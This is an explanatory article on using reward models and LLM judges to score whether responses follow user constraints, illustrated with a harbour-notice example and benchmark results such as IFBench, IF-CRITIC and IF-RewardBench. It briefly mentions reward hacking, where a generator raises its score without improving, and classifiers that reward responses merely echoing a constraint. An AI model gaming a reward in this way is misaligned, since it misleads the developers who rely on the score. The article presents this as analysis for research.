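# Reward models as judges of constraint adherence, and how well they generalise to unseen constraints

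## What does it mean to score constraint adherence with a reward model?

A constraint is a condition that a user adds to a writing task, such as keeping the text short, laying it out as a table, or avoiding jargon. A reward model is a second model that reads a request and a response and returns a score, which is higher for better responses. Developers use the score to choose among several responses or to train the generator, the language model that writes them. If the score also tracked whether a response follows its constraints, one reward model could replace a separate check for every constraint a user might think of. Training data can't include all of those constraints, so the reward model's usefulness for this purpose depends on how well it handles constraints it wasn't trained on.

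Suppose a port authority asks for a notice telling boat owners about a closure for dredging, with three constraints: at most 80 words, the word "harbour" exactly twice, and a formal tone. Response A reads: "Owners should note that the harbour will close for dredging from 3 to 7 March. Vessels must leave their berths by noon on 2 March. The harbour office will answer enquiries on weekdays." Response B is the same except that the last sentence has "port office" instead of "harbour office". Both are formal and 33 words long, but B uses "harbour" only once, so only A satisfies all three constraints. A reader judging only quality would probably rate them equal, and might even prefer B for avoiding a repetition.

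### Hard and soft constraints

The word limit and the keyword count are hard constraints, because a short program, called a code checker, can count the words and return yes or no. The formal tone is a soft constraint, because deciding whether a text is formal takes a judgement about meaning. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction, and *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) makes it under the names "verifiable" and "judged". Planning research uses the words "hard" and "soft" in an older sense. In *U-Define* (2026), a solution must meet a hard constraint to be valid, while a soft constraint is a preference. For language models the distinction concerns only how a constraint is checked, so the port authority may care more about the tone than about the word count.

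The line between hard and soft constraints is a matter of convention. Peng and colleagues treat length, format and keywords as hard and everything else as soft. By that definition, about 77.7% of the constraints in their training data are soft. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) classes the structure of a response as a soft constraint, along with style and method of reasoning, so a demand for a particular layout could count as either hard or soft. The 77.7% also doesn't show what users ask for, because a language model wrote most of the constraints in that data by looking at existing responses and describing conditions they already met.

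Checking a constraint on tone, such as formality, requires something that can interpret the sentence. A program that only looks for slang words and contractions would pass the sarcastic "Owners will be delighted to learn that the harbour is shut yet again". The check can instead use an LLM judge, which is a general language model prompted with the response and a question about it, or a reward model trained for the purpose. Peng and colleagues compared automatically generated code with a judge, a reasoning model named QwQ-32B, on pairs of responses in which one response broke a constraint. When the broken constraint was soft, the code picked the better response 13.2% of the time and the judge 48.1%. When it was hard, the code picked the better response 60.6% of the time and the judge 31.5%. Ties probably count as misses, which would explain why three of these four figures are below the 50%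 expected from random guessing.

A soft constraint needs a judge, and the judge makes errors. Goldstein and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators and measured an F1 score of 0.73. F1 accounts for both misses and false alarms, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement.

### IFEval and its templates

Current research on constraints began with hard constraints. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) observed that no clear standard exists for an instruction such as writing in a funny tone. They therefore built a benchmark, IFEval, entirely from conditions that a program can check. It has 25 fill-in templates, including "at most {N} words" and one that requires a given word a given number of times. The first two constraints on the port authority's notice are instances of these. A "constraint type" is roughly a template of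 this sort, a family of constraints that differ only in their values. Zhou and colleagues used the templates to make 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints, and then rephrased the prompts. Without the rephrasing, a good result might have shown only that a model could handle one particular phrase.

Even hard constraints can be ambiguous. One IFEval constraint asks for an email that ends with a set postscript. If a model puts the postscript in bold, the formatting asterisks break an exact text match. Zhou and colleagues report both a strict score and a loose one, which repeats the check after removing such marks and the first or last line. The harbour notice has a similar problem, because someone has to decide whether "harbourmaster" counts as "harbour" before a program can check for the word.

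GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of the IFEval prompts in 2023. Two years later, models with as few as two billion parameters scored above 80%, according to *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025). Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had fitted their models to IFEval's 25 constraint templates, and tested this with 58 new code-checkable constraints, called IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50%. The response pairs that Peng and colleagues used come from a different 2025 benchmark with the same name. In Peng's IFBench, a judge picks which of two finished responses follows the instruction better, whereas in Pyatkin's a model has to write the response.

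Newer models still have this difficulty. In October 2026, Goldstein and colleagues published results for document-drafting tasks. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 where each constraint applied to one section of the document, and 0.71 where the constraints applied to the whole response. None of the 17 models they tested scored above 0.85 on any set with whole-response constraints.

### From a score to a trained generator

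*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a standard reward model as a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a single number. Developers train it on pairs of responses, one marked as better, with a loss function that pushes the better one's score above the other's. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because the prediction of which response is better depends only on the difference between their scores. A score of 4.1 for response A is therefore uninformative without a score for response B to compare it with.

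This limits what one can infer from such a model's scores. If A gets 4.1 and B gets 3.6, the reward model has correctly ranked the satisfying response above the violating one, but the scores do not show whether the missing "harbour" caused the difference. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a somewhat stricter test, in which the reward model must score one response that satisfies a constraint above three that violate it, so random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time.

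The simplest way to use the score is best-of-N sampling. The generator writes N candidates and the system returns the one with the highest score; *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) uses 16. The generator does not change. If the prompt asks for a notice that mentions the harbour twice and none of the 16 candidates does, the system returns a notice that violates the constraint, however good the reward model is.

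In reinforcement learning, the generator writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the reward model as learning what to achieve and the generator as learning how to achieve it.

Researchers give different amounts of credit for partial success. Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, reward the fraction of constraints that a response satisfies, so B gets two thirds. Peng and colleagues give one mark for meeting all the hard constraints and one for meeting all the soft ones, then average the two, so B gets one half. All-or-nothing scoring gives B zero. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues observe that one violation often makes a legal template or machine-readable file unusable, which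 is an argument for scoring this way. They use the fraction for training and report the all-or-nothing rate as a separate measure of success.

Most of this work trains the generator with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, the generator writes a group of responses, often 16. Each response gets a reward r and an "advantage" of (r − group mean) / group standard deviation, which determines how strongly training pushes towards or away from that response. For example, if four harbour notices satisfy three, two, two and one of the three constraints, their rewards are 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The mean is 2/3 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. In this group, training pushes neither towards nor away from a notice like B, whose reward is 2/3. Among weaker notices, the same text would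 have a positive advantage, and training would make it more likely despite its violation. If all four notices omit the second "harbour" and get the rest right, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the prompt.

GRPO works with any source of reward, whether a code checker, an LLM judge or a trained reward model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used rules for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, and reward models for general requests. The company did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking, in which the generator raises its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure.

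### Five ways a constraint can be new

"New" can mean several things, and a reward model might handle one kind of newness but fail at another. In the table, the harbour request is the test and the contents of the training data vary.

| What is new | Training contained | The test asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Word limits from 200 to 400 | At most 80 words |
| Wording | Word limits, always phrased "at most N words" | "Please don't let it run past eighty words" |
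| Type | Limits on sentences and paragraphs, none on words | At most 80 words |
| Category | Keywords, formats and tones, but nothing about length | At most 80 words |
| Combination | Word limits, keyword counts and tones, one per request | All three at once |

Pyatkin and colleagues built most of these separations into their experiments on generators. For new values, they trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20. For new types, they wrote 29 training templates that do not overlap with the 58 in the test. They also removed whole categories from training, one at a time, and varied the number of constraints per request from one to six. Strictly, a constraint is "unseen" only if its type or category is new, so a familiar word limit with a new value, such as 80, does not count.

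A code checker and a reward model handle these five cases differently. For the checker, a new value is just a different parameter, and wording doesn't matter because someone has already specified which template applies. It can't check a new type of constraint until someone writes another program. A reward model has only the text of the request to work from. Its advantage is that it will return a score for any constraint, but any of the five changes could make that score inaccurate.

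The scheme fits soft constraints less well. Checking a hard constraint that involves counting is the same operation whether the number is 80 or 300. But if "a {tone} tone" is a template, then "formal" and "wry" are two values of one type, and a judge that recognises a formal tone may be poor at recognising a wry one. A new value in a soft constraint can therefore be as far from the training data as a new type of hard constraint.

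### Two inferences

Anyone who trains a generator on a reward model's view of constraints relies on two inferences, and either can fail while the other holds.

One inference is that a reward model that can tell compliant responses from violating ones on known constraints can also do so on new ones. There is some reason to expect this, since the reward model starts out as a language model trained on text that uses words like "formal" and "at most" in many contexts. But it could also have learned a shortcut. If every length constraint in training was an upper limit, and the violating response was always the longer one, then preferring shorter responses would give perfect results on those constraints but pick the wrong response when a user asked for at least 300 words. Leike and colleagues state the general worry that machine-learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs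 like those they were trained on.

The other inference is that a reward model that discriminates well will train a generator to follow constraints. Leike and colleagues describe a "reward-result gap", in which training produces the wrong behaviour even with a correct reward, for instance because the generator explores too little and so rarely writes a response worth rewarding. An imperfect reward model can cause further problems. Tests of discrimination often use responses from several different models, which may differ in obvious ways, whereas GRPO needs a ranking of perhaps sixteen notices from one generator, which may differ by a word, as A and B do. The generator also changes as it trains, and its later responses may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data, even when the constraint is an old one. However, a reward model whose errors are random could still improve the generator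 on average. A reward model's score on Peng's IFBench therefore does not establish how training with it would change a generator's score on Pyatkin's.

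## How is a reward model trained to recognise a violated constraint?

A reward model learns about constraints from labelled responses. Labels that rank two whole responses are used to train a scalar preference model. Labels that mark a single constraint as met or broken are used to train a classifier that takes one constraint at a time or, if they include a written explanation, a verifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

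### One score for the whole response

The standard reward model described earlier is a scalar preference model. It gives a request and response one score, r, and the label on each training pair records only which response an annotator preferred. The usual loss comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

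loss = −log σ(r_A − r_B)

In the earlier example, notice A scored 4.1 and notice B, which has only one "harbour", scored 3.6. The gap is 0.5, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 62%. If the annotator did prefer A, the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. Training then raises A's score and lowers B's, and the adjustments shrink as the gap widens. At a gap of 3, the loss is only 0.05.

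If the annotator preferred B because it avoids a repetition, the same scores give a loss of 0.97 and training pushes them in the opposite direction. The label records only which response the annotator preferred, not whether the keyword was missing. Over many pairs the model may learn that a missing keyword counts against a response, but only mixed in with everything else annotators like, such as fluency and detail.

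In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow, such as "Do not offer financial advice". When they trained a generator on a Bradley-Terry preference model alone, people preferred its responses more often, but it also broke the rules more often. They suggest that many of the raters who supplied the preference data had never worked with the rules, and so may have picked rule-breaking responses without realising it.

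### One constraint at a time

The second design makes the constraint a separate input. A classifier f(o, c) takes a response o and a constraint c, and returns an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that o satisfies c. The label y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[y log f(o, c) + (1 − y) log(1 − f(o, c))]

Let c be "use the word 'harbour' exactly twice", and suppose f returns 0.9 for notice A and 0.3 for notice B. A's label is 1, so its loss is −log 0.9, or 0.11. B's label is 0, so its loss is −log 0.7, or 0.36. The total is 0.46. The Bradley-Terry loss above depends only on the gap between two scores, whereas this loss depends on f's output for each notice separately. If both notices left out the second "harbour", training could push both outputs towards 0, but a preference label would still have to rank one above the other or record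 a tie.

The dialogue agent Sparrow had an early model of this kind alongside its preference model. Glaese and colleagues collected 14,576 dialogues in which they showed a participant one rule, asked them to talk the agent into breaking it, and then asked whether it had done so. They fine-tuned the last 16 layers of the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla on a template with a dialogue, the text of a rule and a question about whether Sparrow had followed it. Training raised the probability of whichever answer, "Yes" or "No", matched the participant's judgement, which amounts to cross-entropy on a binary label. The rules came from the developers and applied to every conversation, unlike a user's constraint on one response, but the model's task was the same.

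To test whether separate rules helped, Glaese and colleagues compared this rule model with a general safety classifier that wasn't given a rule. Both predicted whether a dialogue broke any rule. The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen violating dialogue gets a higher violation score than a randomly chosen compliant one. Trained on 70% of 538 dialogues, the rule model reached 0.85 and the general classifier 0.77. With half of that training data, they reached 0.81 and 0.69. The rule's text probably accounts for some of the gain, but the two models also had different output layers and learned from different labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text.

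It also doesn't show whether the rule model could handle a new rule. Glaese and colleagues split their data at random by dialogue, so the test covered rules from training, and they report no test on a rule left out of training. One result weakly suggests that knowledge of one rule did not transfer easily to others. Training failed to make Sparrow more resistant on several rules with relatively little data, including those against insults and stereotypes, which had about 550 ratings each, compared with 4,302 for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions. Glaese and colleagues suggest the shortage of data as one cause, but they also blame unreliable search results.

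### Labels taken from the instructions

Human ratings for thousands of responses are expensive, and each new constraint type needs new ratings. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He et al., 2025) replaced these ratings with labels based on how each response was produced. *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He et al., 2025) applied the same method to a wider range of generators.

They started with 3,000 requests and had GPT-4o write up to five constraints for each. They then built a series of prompts, the first with one constraint, the next with two, and so on, and had a model respond to each. Call the response to the first k constraints o_k. It was written with constraint c_k in the prompt, so it becomes a positive example for c_k. The response just before it, o_(k−1), was written without c_k and becomes the negative example. The classifier's loss adds up both:

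loss = −Σ [log f(o_k, c_k) + log(1 − f(o_(k−1), c_k))]

For the harbour notice, the construction gives these labels:

| Constraint added | Positive example (label 1) | Negative example (label 0) | When the negative label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 80 words | Notice written with the limit | Notice written for the bare request | The first notice was already short |
| "Harbour" exactly twice | Notice written with both constraints | Notice written with the limit only | The earlier notice happened to use the word twice |
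| Formal tone | Notice written with all three | Notice written with the first two | The earlier notice was already formal, which is likely for a port authority |

Ren and colleagues use code checkers for hard constraints and this classifier for soft ones, although their examples of soft constraints include a 25-word limit, which code could check.

The third row shows the main weakness. Suppose the classifier correctly returns 0.95 for a notice that was already formal before the formality constraint was added. The loss would be 0.05 with the right label but is 3.0 with the constructed label of 0, so training pushes the classifier strongly in the wrong direction. Some constraints in the training data seem especially prone to this mislabelling. One of Ren and colleagues' examples forbids responses about political topics, a constraint that an ordinary response to most requests would satisfy anyway.

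Suppose a share p of the negative examples are mislabelled because they already satisfy the constraint. If every positive example also satisfies it, and the classifier cannot tell the two groups of compliant responses apart, then for each compliant response labelled 1 there are p labelled 0. The output that minimises the loss for a compliant response is therefore 1 / (1 + p), which is 0.67 when p is 0.5 and 0.53 when p is 0.9. Violating responses still get 0, so compliant ones still rank higher, but at p = 0.9 only one negative in ten is a real violation. The scores also become uneven across constraints, which matters because Ren and colleagues average them into one reward. Satisfying a constraint that most responses meet by default would add about half as much to that reward as satisfying one that responses rarely meet by chance.

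The positive and negative responses may be less alike than assumed. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the constraint is to impose a time limit on a role-play. The positive response includes the words "To introduce a time constraint for the role-play, we can say", while the negative doesn't mention time. A classifier could separate the two by checking whether the response repeats the constraint's words. It would then give a high score to a response that says it will use a formal tone but doesn't.

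Positives can also be wrong, because a model given five constraints may miss one. *Beyond the Trade-off* describes o_k as only "likely to satisfy" its constraint but asserts that the earlier response, o_(k−1), "does not". *Instructions are all you need* claims only that o_k shows stronger adherence than o_(k−1). That is easier to defend, but it would justify only a preference for o_k, and the loss still labels o_(k−1) as 0.

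Both papers report high agreement between this construction and human judgement. Ren and colleagues took 50 groups from the training data, each with an instruction containing five constraints and the five responses written with one to five of them. Three computer science students ranked the responses by how well they satisfied all five constraints, and a majority vote settled disagreements. The researchers compared that ranking with the order in which the constraints had been added. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.94. Without ties, this means 97% of pairs matched. A second measure, position consistency, was also 97%.

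An agreement of 94% or 97% doesn't estimate how many labels are correct, because the students ranked responses while the classifier trains on yes-or-no labels. Suppose formality is the fifth constraint, and o_4 and o_5 are both formal. The annotation guide told students to rank similar responses by which one satisfied the constraints more clearly, so they could put o_5 first and agree with the construction even though the label of 0 for o_4 would be wrong.

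A more direct check replaced the constructed labels with human ones and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on the held-out 10% of the data was 85.3% with constructed labels and 86.1% with human labels. The full set has 14,058 examples, so the difference is about 11 test cases, which is within chance variation. This is good evidence that the labelling errors do little harm overall, provided that the test used human labels, which is unclear from the paper. If the test used constructed labels, a classifier that had learned the labelling errors would be marked correct for repeating them. Either way, the test examples come from the same collection as the training data, so the result is little evidence of how well the classifier handles unseen constraints.

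Ren and colleagues also compared the classifier with a model trained on the Bradley-Terry loss, again measuring agreement with human rankings. With five constraints per request, tau was 0.61 for the classifier and 0.49 for the Bradley-Terry model. With four, the values were 0.63 and 0.59, so the classifier's advantage may depend on how many constraints a single score has to cover. QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model that judged each constraint separately, reached 0.75 with five constraints, but it took 37 seconds per group, compared with 0.3 seconds for the classifier.

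### Reasoning before the verdict

QwQ-32B needs that time because it writes out its reasoning. A generative verifier also writes out its reasoning, but it is trained for the task. Given notice B and the keyword constraint, it might write that "harbour" appears in the first sentence, that the last sentence has "port office" instead, and that the count is therefore one. It then writes its verdict. The training labels are complete written assessments, and the basic loss is the standard language-model loss, the negative log probability of each word in the target text.

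Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025; presented at ACL in July 2026) trained IF-CRITIC, a verifier with 14 billion parameters. A separate model first extracts the constraints from a request into a checklist. IF-CRITIC then takes the request, the response and the checklist, and writes an explanation and a verdict for each constraint in one pass. The reward is the share of constraints it judges to be met.

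For training data, Wen and colleagues gathered 55,000 requests and two responses to each, from a pool of 15 models. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, wrote five assessments of every response. The researchers then filtered these in four steps:

1. Two other language models checked whether each explanation was correct and matched its verdict. Failures at this step made up 11.3% of the data.
2. For length constraints, a language model extracted the relevant part of the response and a Python script measured it. DeepSeek-R1 then revised its assessment to fit the measurement.
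3. A majority vote among the remaining assessments decided each verdict. Wen and colleagues dropped a constraint if less than 75% of the assessments agreed, so a split of three to two was not enough.
4. Among the explanations that supported the winning verdict, they kept the one most similar to the others.

In a manual check of 353 constraints, 96% of the resulting verdicts and 92% of the explanations were fully correct.

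Wen and colleagues used 60% of this data for ordinary fine-tuning and the rest for a second stage that concentrates on mistakes. They had the fine-tuned model write ten assessments of a response and picked one with at least one wrong verdict. They then made a corrected copy, replacing only the faulty parts with explanations from other attempts that had reached the right verdict. The loss for this stage, direct preference optimisation, has the Bradley-Terry form but replaces r with a multiple of how much more probable the text has become since the stage began. The two texts differ only where the verdict was wrong, so the reason for the preference is known, unlike with an ordinary preference label.

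The Python measurements mattered most among the four filters. Removing them lowered the average of the F1 scores for satisfied and violated constraints from 0.895 to 0.825 on Multi-IF, a benchmark of constraints that code can check. The finished verifier cannot run those scripts, so the gain must come from learning to count more accurately in text. Wen and colleagues did not extend this step to keywords or layout.

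Wen and colleagues tested IF-CRITIC on 5,335 constraints from four sets, about a quarter of them violated. Its average F1 was 0.866, against 0.857 for Google's Gemini-3-Pro and 0.849 for OpenAI's o4-mini, each with whichever prompt suited it better. For violations alone, IF-CRITIC scored 0.81 on the researchers' own test set, where the best competitor scored 0.75. On Multi-IF, whose constraints a program can check, it scored 0.84, behind o4-mini, a general model, at 0.90. The results don't separate constraint types that were in the training data from types that weren't.

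Wen and colleagues also tested both models on pairs in which only one response satisfied every constraint. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar preference model with 8 billion parameters, picked the right response in 57% to 71% of pairs, depending on the test set, where guessing would give 50%. IF-CRITIC picked it in 88% to 98%, but its figures are inflated because Wen and colleagues removed every pair to which it gave equal scores, and each of those ties was a failure to tell the responses apart. Skywork-Reward-V2's accuracy is still low, and it also did worse as a training reward. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter generator's score on the first turn of Multi-IF rose from 76.1 to 81.9 with IF-CRITIC and fell to 75.3 with Skywork-Reward-V2.

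### What each design can use when a constraint is new

Suppose the port authority adds a requirement that every time be on the 24-hour clock, a constraint that wasn't in any of the training data. Notice A tells owners to leave "by noon", so it now violates a constraint.

A scalar preference model receives the new sentence as part of the request. But its training never required it to judge any one constraint separately, so how much the sentence changes the score depends on the patterns the model learned. If it mostly learned to give clear and polite notices high scores, A will keep its high score.

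A classifier receives the constraint's text as half of its input, so it can give the same notice different scores under different constraints. But it produces the score without generating any intermediate text, so it must rely on whatever links between constraints and responses its weights already hold. Pretraining may have linked "24-hour clock" to strings like "12:00", but the classifier may equally have learned to reward any response that echoes the constraint. Ren and colleagues also leave the original request out of the input, so their classifier could not judge a constraint such as "use the same sign-off as in my draft". Sparrow's rule model avoids this problem because its input contains the whole dialogue.

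A verifier can apply the constraint's text in steps. It can list the times in the notice, find only "noon", and compare that with what the constraint requires, even if no training example involved clock times. RewardAnything and R3, two reward models for general quality, likewise take their criteria as text. The verifier's accuracy at each step still depends on its training. IF-CRITIC's training data included measured lengths but not measured keyword counts, so it may interpret a new counting constraint correctly and still miscount.

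## How accurately do reward models and judges detect violations?

Researchers test a reward model or an LLM judge on responses whose correct labels they already know, and count how often its output matches those labels. The simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model ranks the response that satisfies the constraint above the one that violates it. Random guessing gives 50%. The result depends a lot on where the violating responses come from, because if they are also badly written, a model can reject them without detecting any violation.

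### Tests built from pairs of responses

In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 response pairs. Of these, 319 are adversarial, meaning that the wrong response is designed to be the more attractive one. For the largest adversarial group, they took an instruction, found a similar one in the same dataset, and paired a weak model's answer to the first with a more polished answer to the second. They discarded candidate pairs that ChatGPT-based evaluators mostly got right, then checked the rest by hand. Expert annotators agreed on 94% of the final labels. GPT-4's accuracy on the adversarial pairs averaged 73% with a plain prompt and 83% with the best of several elaborate ones.

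LLMBar reveals fairly little about constraints, because a bad response such as the notice about a regatta fails the task itself, so a model can reject it without checking any added condition. The test has also become easier over time, since it was built from pairs that fooled ChatGPT. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), from the group that trained the IF-CRITIC verifier, tested newer models on the adversarial pairs. Gemini-3-Flash got 88.7% right, and the scalar preference model Skywork-Reward-V2 got 88.1%.

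Other tests use violations that models commit by accident. For the test known here as Peng's IFBench, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, had GPT-4o write eight responses to each instruction. They then paired a response that satisfied every constraint with one that didn't, which gave 444 pairs. Because one model wrote both responses, differences in style give little away. Accuracy fell steeply as the violating response came closer to compliance:

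| Constraints violated | Pairs | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | GPT-4o as judge | o3-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 47 | 87.2% | 85.1% | 81.9% |
| Two | 133 | 68.4% | 66.2% | 76.3% |
| One | 264 | 56.1% | 54.4% | 64.6% |

Harbour notice B, with its missing keyword, belongs in the last row, where the reward model and GPT-4o did little better than guessing. RewardAgent, which Peng and colleagues built by adding code checks to a reward model, reached 78.0% there. The labels are the test's weak point, because Wen and colleagues list GPT-4o as the annotator, with no human check. A wrong label matters most when a single constraint separates the two responses.

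Code can supply more reliable labels, but only for hard constraints. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used code to label one part of a benchmark called PPE. They took prompts from IFEval, sampled 32 responses to each from one of four models, and ran IFEval's checks on the responses. They dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses passed, and drew five pairs of responses from each remaining prompt, for a total of 2,560 pairs. Every reward model and judge scored between 54% and 64%, while a baseline that used only verbosity scored 52%. The constraints come from IFEval's public templates, so a newer reward model could score well because its training data included them.

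The "Precise IF" part of RewardBench 2 avoids those templates. Malik and colleagues took 160 prompts written by people and added one constraint to each from the taxonomy of Pyatkin's IFBench. They used code to label the responses and checked by hand that following the constraint hadn't made the compliant response worse in other ways. Skywork-Reward-V2 did best, ranking the compliant response above all three violating ones for 66.3% of prompts, compared with 61.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 160 prompts, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so that difference could be due to chance. Each prompt has only one added constraint, so the test doesn't measure whether a model would notice one violation among five constraints.

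Dedicated reward models seem to have improved less than general models. Across all 444 pairs of Peng's IFBench, the 2025 results average about 63% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and 61% for GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues later measured 62.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer and smaller model in the same series, and 80.2% for Gemini-3-Flash. Both groups got nearly identical results for a third reward model, InternLM2-20B-Reward, so a difference in method probably doesn't explain the general models' larger improvement.

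### Scoring verdicts and rankings

A pair test asks only which response is better. Training with GRPO needs an ordering of a whole group, and a judge that checks constraints separately can also be right about one and wrong about another. Suppose the port authority has notices A and B from before, a short but chatty notice C that uses "harbour" once, and a formal notice D that uses it twice but runs to 95 words. A judge makes two mistakes:

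| Notice | At most 80 words | "Harbour" exactly twice | Formal tone | Constraints met | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Met | Met (judge: violated) | Met | 3 of 3 | 2/3 |
| B | Met | Violated (judge: met) | Met | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| C | Met | Violated | Violated | 1 of 3 | 1/3 |
| D | Violated | Met | Met | 2 of 3 | 2/3 |

For the violated constraints, precision is the share of the judge's "violated" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of real violations that it finds. F1 combines them:

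F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The judge returns "violated" four times and is right three times. There are four real violations, so it misses one. Precision, recall and F1 for violations are all 0.75. For satisfied constraints, all three are 7/8, or 0.875.

Scoring the ranking requires a true order to compare it with. Wen and colleagues use only pairs in which one response Pareto-dominates the other, meaning that it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. Here A dominates B, C and D, and B dominates C. The pairs B–D and C–D are excluded because they have no agreed order. Counting satisfied constraints would put D above C, for example, but a user with a strict word limit might prefer C because D breaks the limit.

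Kendall's tau-b is a version of the tau that Ren and colleagues used, adjusted for ties in the judge's scores. If R of the four remaining pairs are in the right order, W are in the wrong order and the judge ties T of them, then

τ_b = (R − W) / √((R + W)(R + W + T))

The full formula also allows for ties in the true order, which dominance pairs never have. The judge correctly ranks A and B above C, wrongly ranks B above A, and ties A with D, so τ_b = (2 − 1) / √(3 × 4), or about 0.29. Without ties, τ_b is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one.

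The judge gets ten of its twelve verdicts right but ranks the notices poorly, because both mistakes are about the same keyword, and they fall on the two notices that differ only in that keyword. If these scores were used as the reward in GRPO, B would get an advantage of about +1.4 and A would get zero, so training would push the generator towards leaving out the second "harbour".

### Checking constraints one by one

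IF-RewardBench, which Wen and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, applies these measures to 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each. The instructions come from public benchmarks, real chats and a language model. Of these instructions, 393 are single requests, 202 depend on earlier turns of a conversation, and 247 come with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from a developer that takes priority over the user's. For each instruction, one of 16 language models wrote eight responses. The benchmark includes the 6,011 responses that belonged to at least one usable pair.

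Twenty-two college students labelled whether each response followed each constraint, except where a checking script already existed. Two annotators judged every response and a third inspected a sample. Wen and colleagues then formed all the Pareto-dominance pairs, had two annotators review each one, and kept the 9,145 pairs (71.2%) that both accepted. The better response is the longer one in 49% of the kept pairs, so preferring longer responses doesn't help a judge.

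The review also removed pairs in which the violating response was better in another way, such as writing quality. This makes the labels cleaner but excludes cases that matter in training, such as an excellent notice that breaks the word limit. A model that confuses quality with compliance would probably do worse on such pairs than on IF-RewardBench.

The table gives the main results. For the first three columns of figures, the judge received a checklist of the constraints and gave a verdict on each. The response's score was the share of "followed" verdicts. For the last column, the judge assessed whole responses without a checklist.

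| Judge | F1, satisfied | F1, violated | τ_b with checklist | τ_b, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
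| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 | 0.048 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | – | – | – | 0.133 |
| Always "followed" | about 0.85 | 0 | no ranking | – |

The human figures come from annotators who did not label the data. They disagree with the labels fairly often, so the human score of 0.755 reflects how ambiguous some constraints are, and a judge could in principle exceed it. Gemini-3-Pro scores well below it, but the strongest judges in the table date from late 2025, and newer models have probably narrowed the gap.

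The F1 scores for satisfied constraints are high but mean little, as the last row shows. The responses follow 74.6% of their constraints, so a judge that always returned "followed" would have a precision of 0.746 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 2 × 0.746 / 1.746, or about 0.85. Its F1 on violated constraints would be 0, because it would never find a violation. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct scores 0.840 on satisfied constraints, about the same as this constant judge. The comparison is approximate, because the 0.85 pools all constraints, while Wen and colleagues compute F1 for each example and then average. Examples with many violations lower that average, so the constant judge would probably score slightly below 0.85 by their method.

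Plain accuracy has the same problem. In *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), people labelled 653 constraints as satisfied, partly satisfied or violated, and 555 were satisfied. A judge that always answered "satisfied" would be right 85.0% of the time. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 85.8% of the time, and with reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 82.8% and GPT-5.2 80.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore mislabelled more of the satisfied constraints than it labelled correctly among the other 98. Its labels were still far more informative than a constant "satisfied". Its F1 scores for the three labels averaged 0.637, the highest of any judge, compared with 0.31 for always answering "satisfied".

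Judges struggled most with partly satisfied constraints, which they labelled satisfied more often than partly satisfied. Their verdicts also varied when Lee and colleagues asked the same question five times with random sampling. GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave inconsistent answers for 14.7% of constraints, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 5.2%. In training, this variation would add noise to the reward.

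### One call or several

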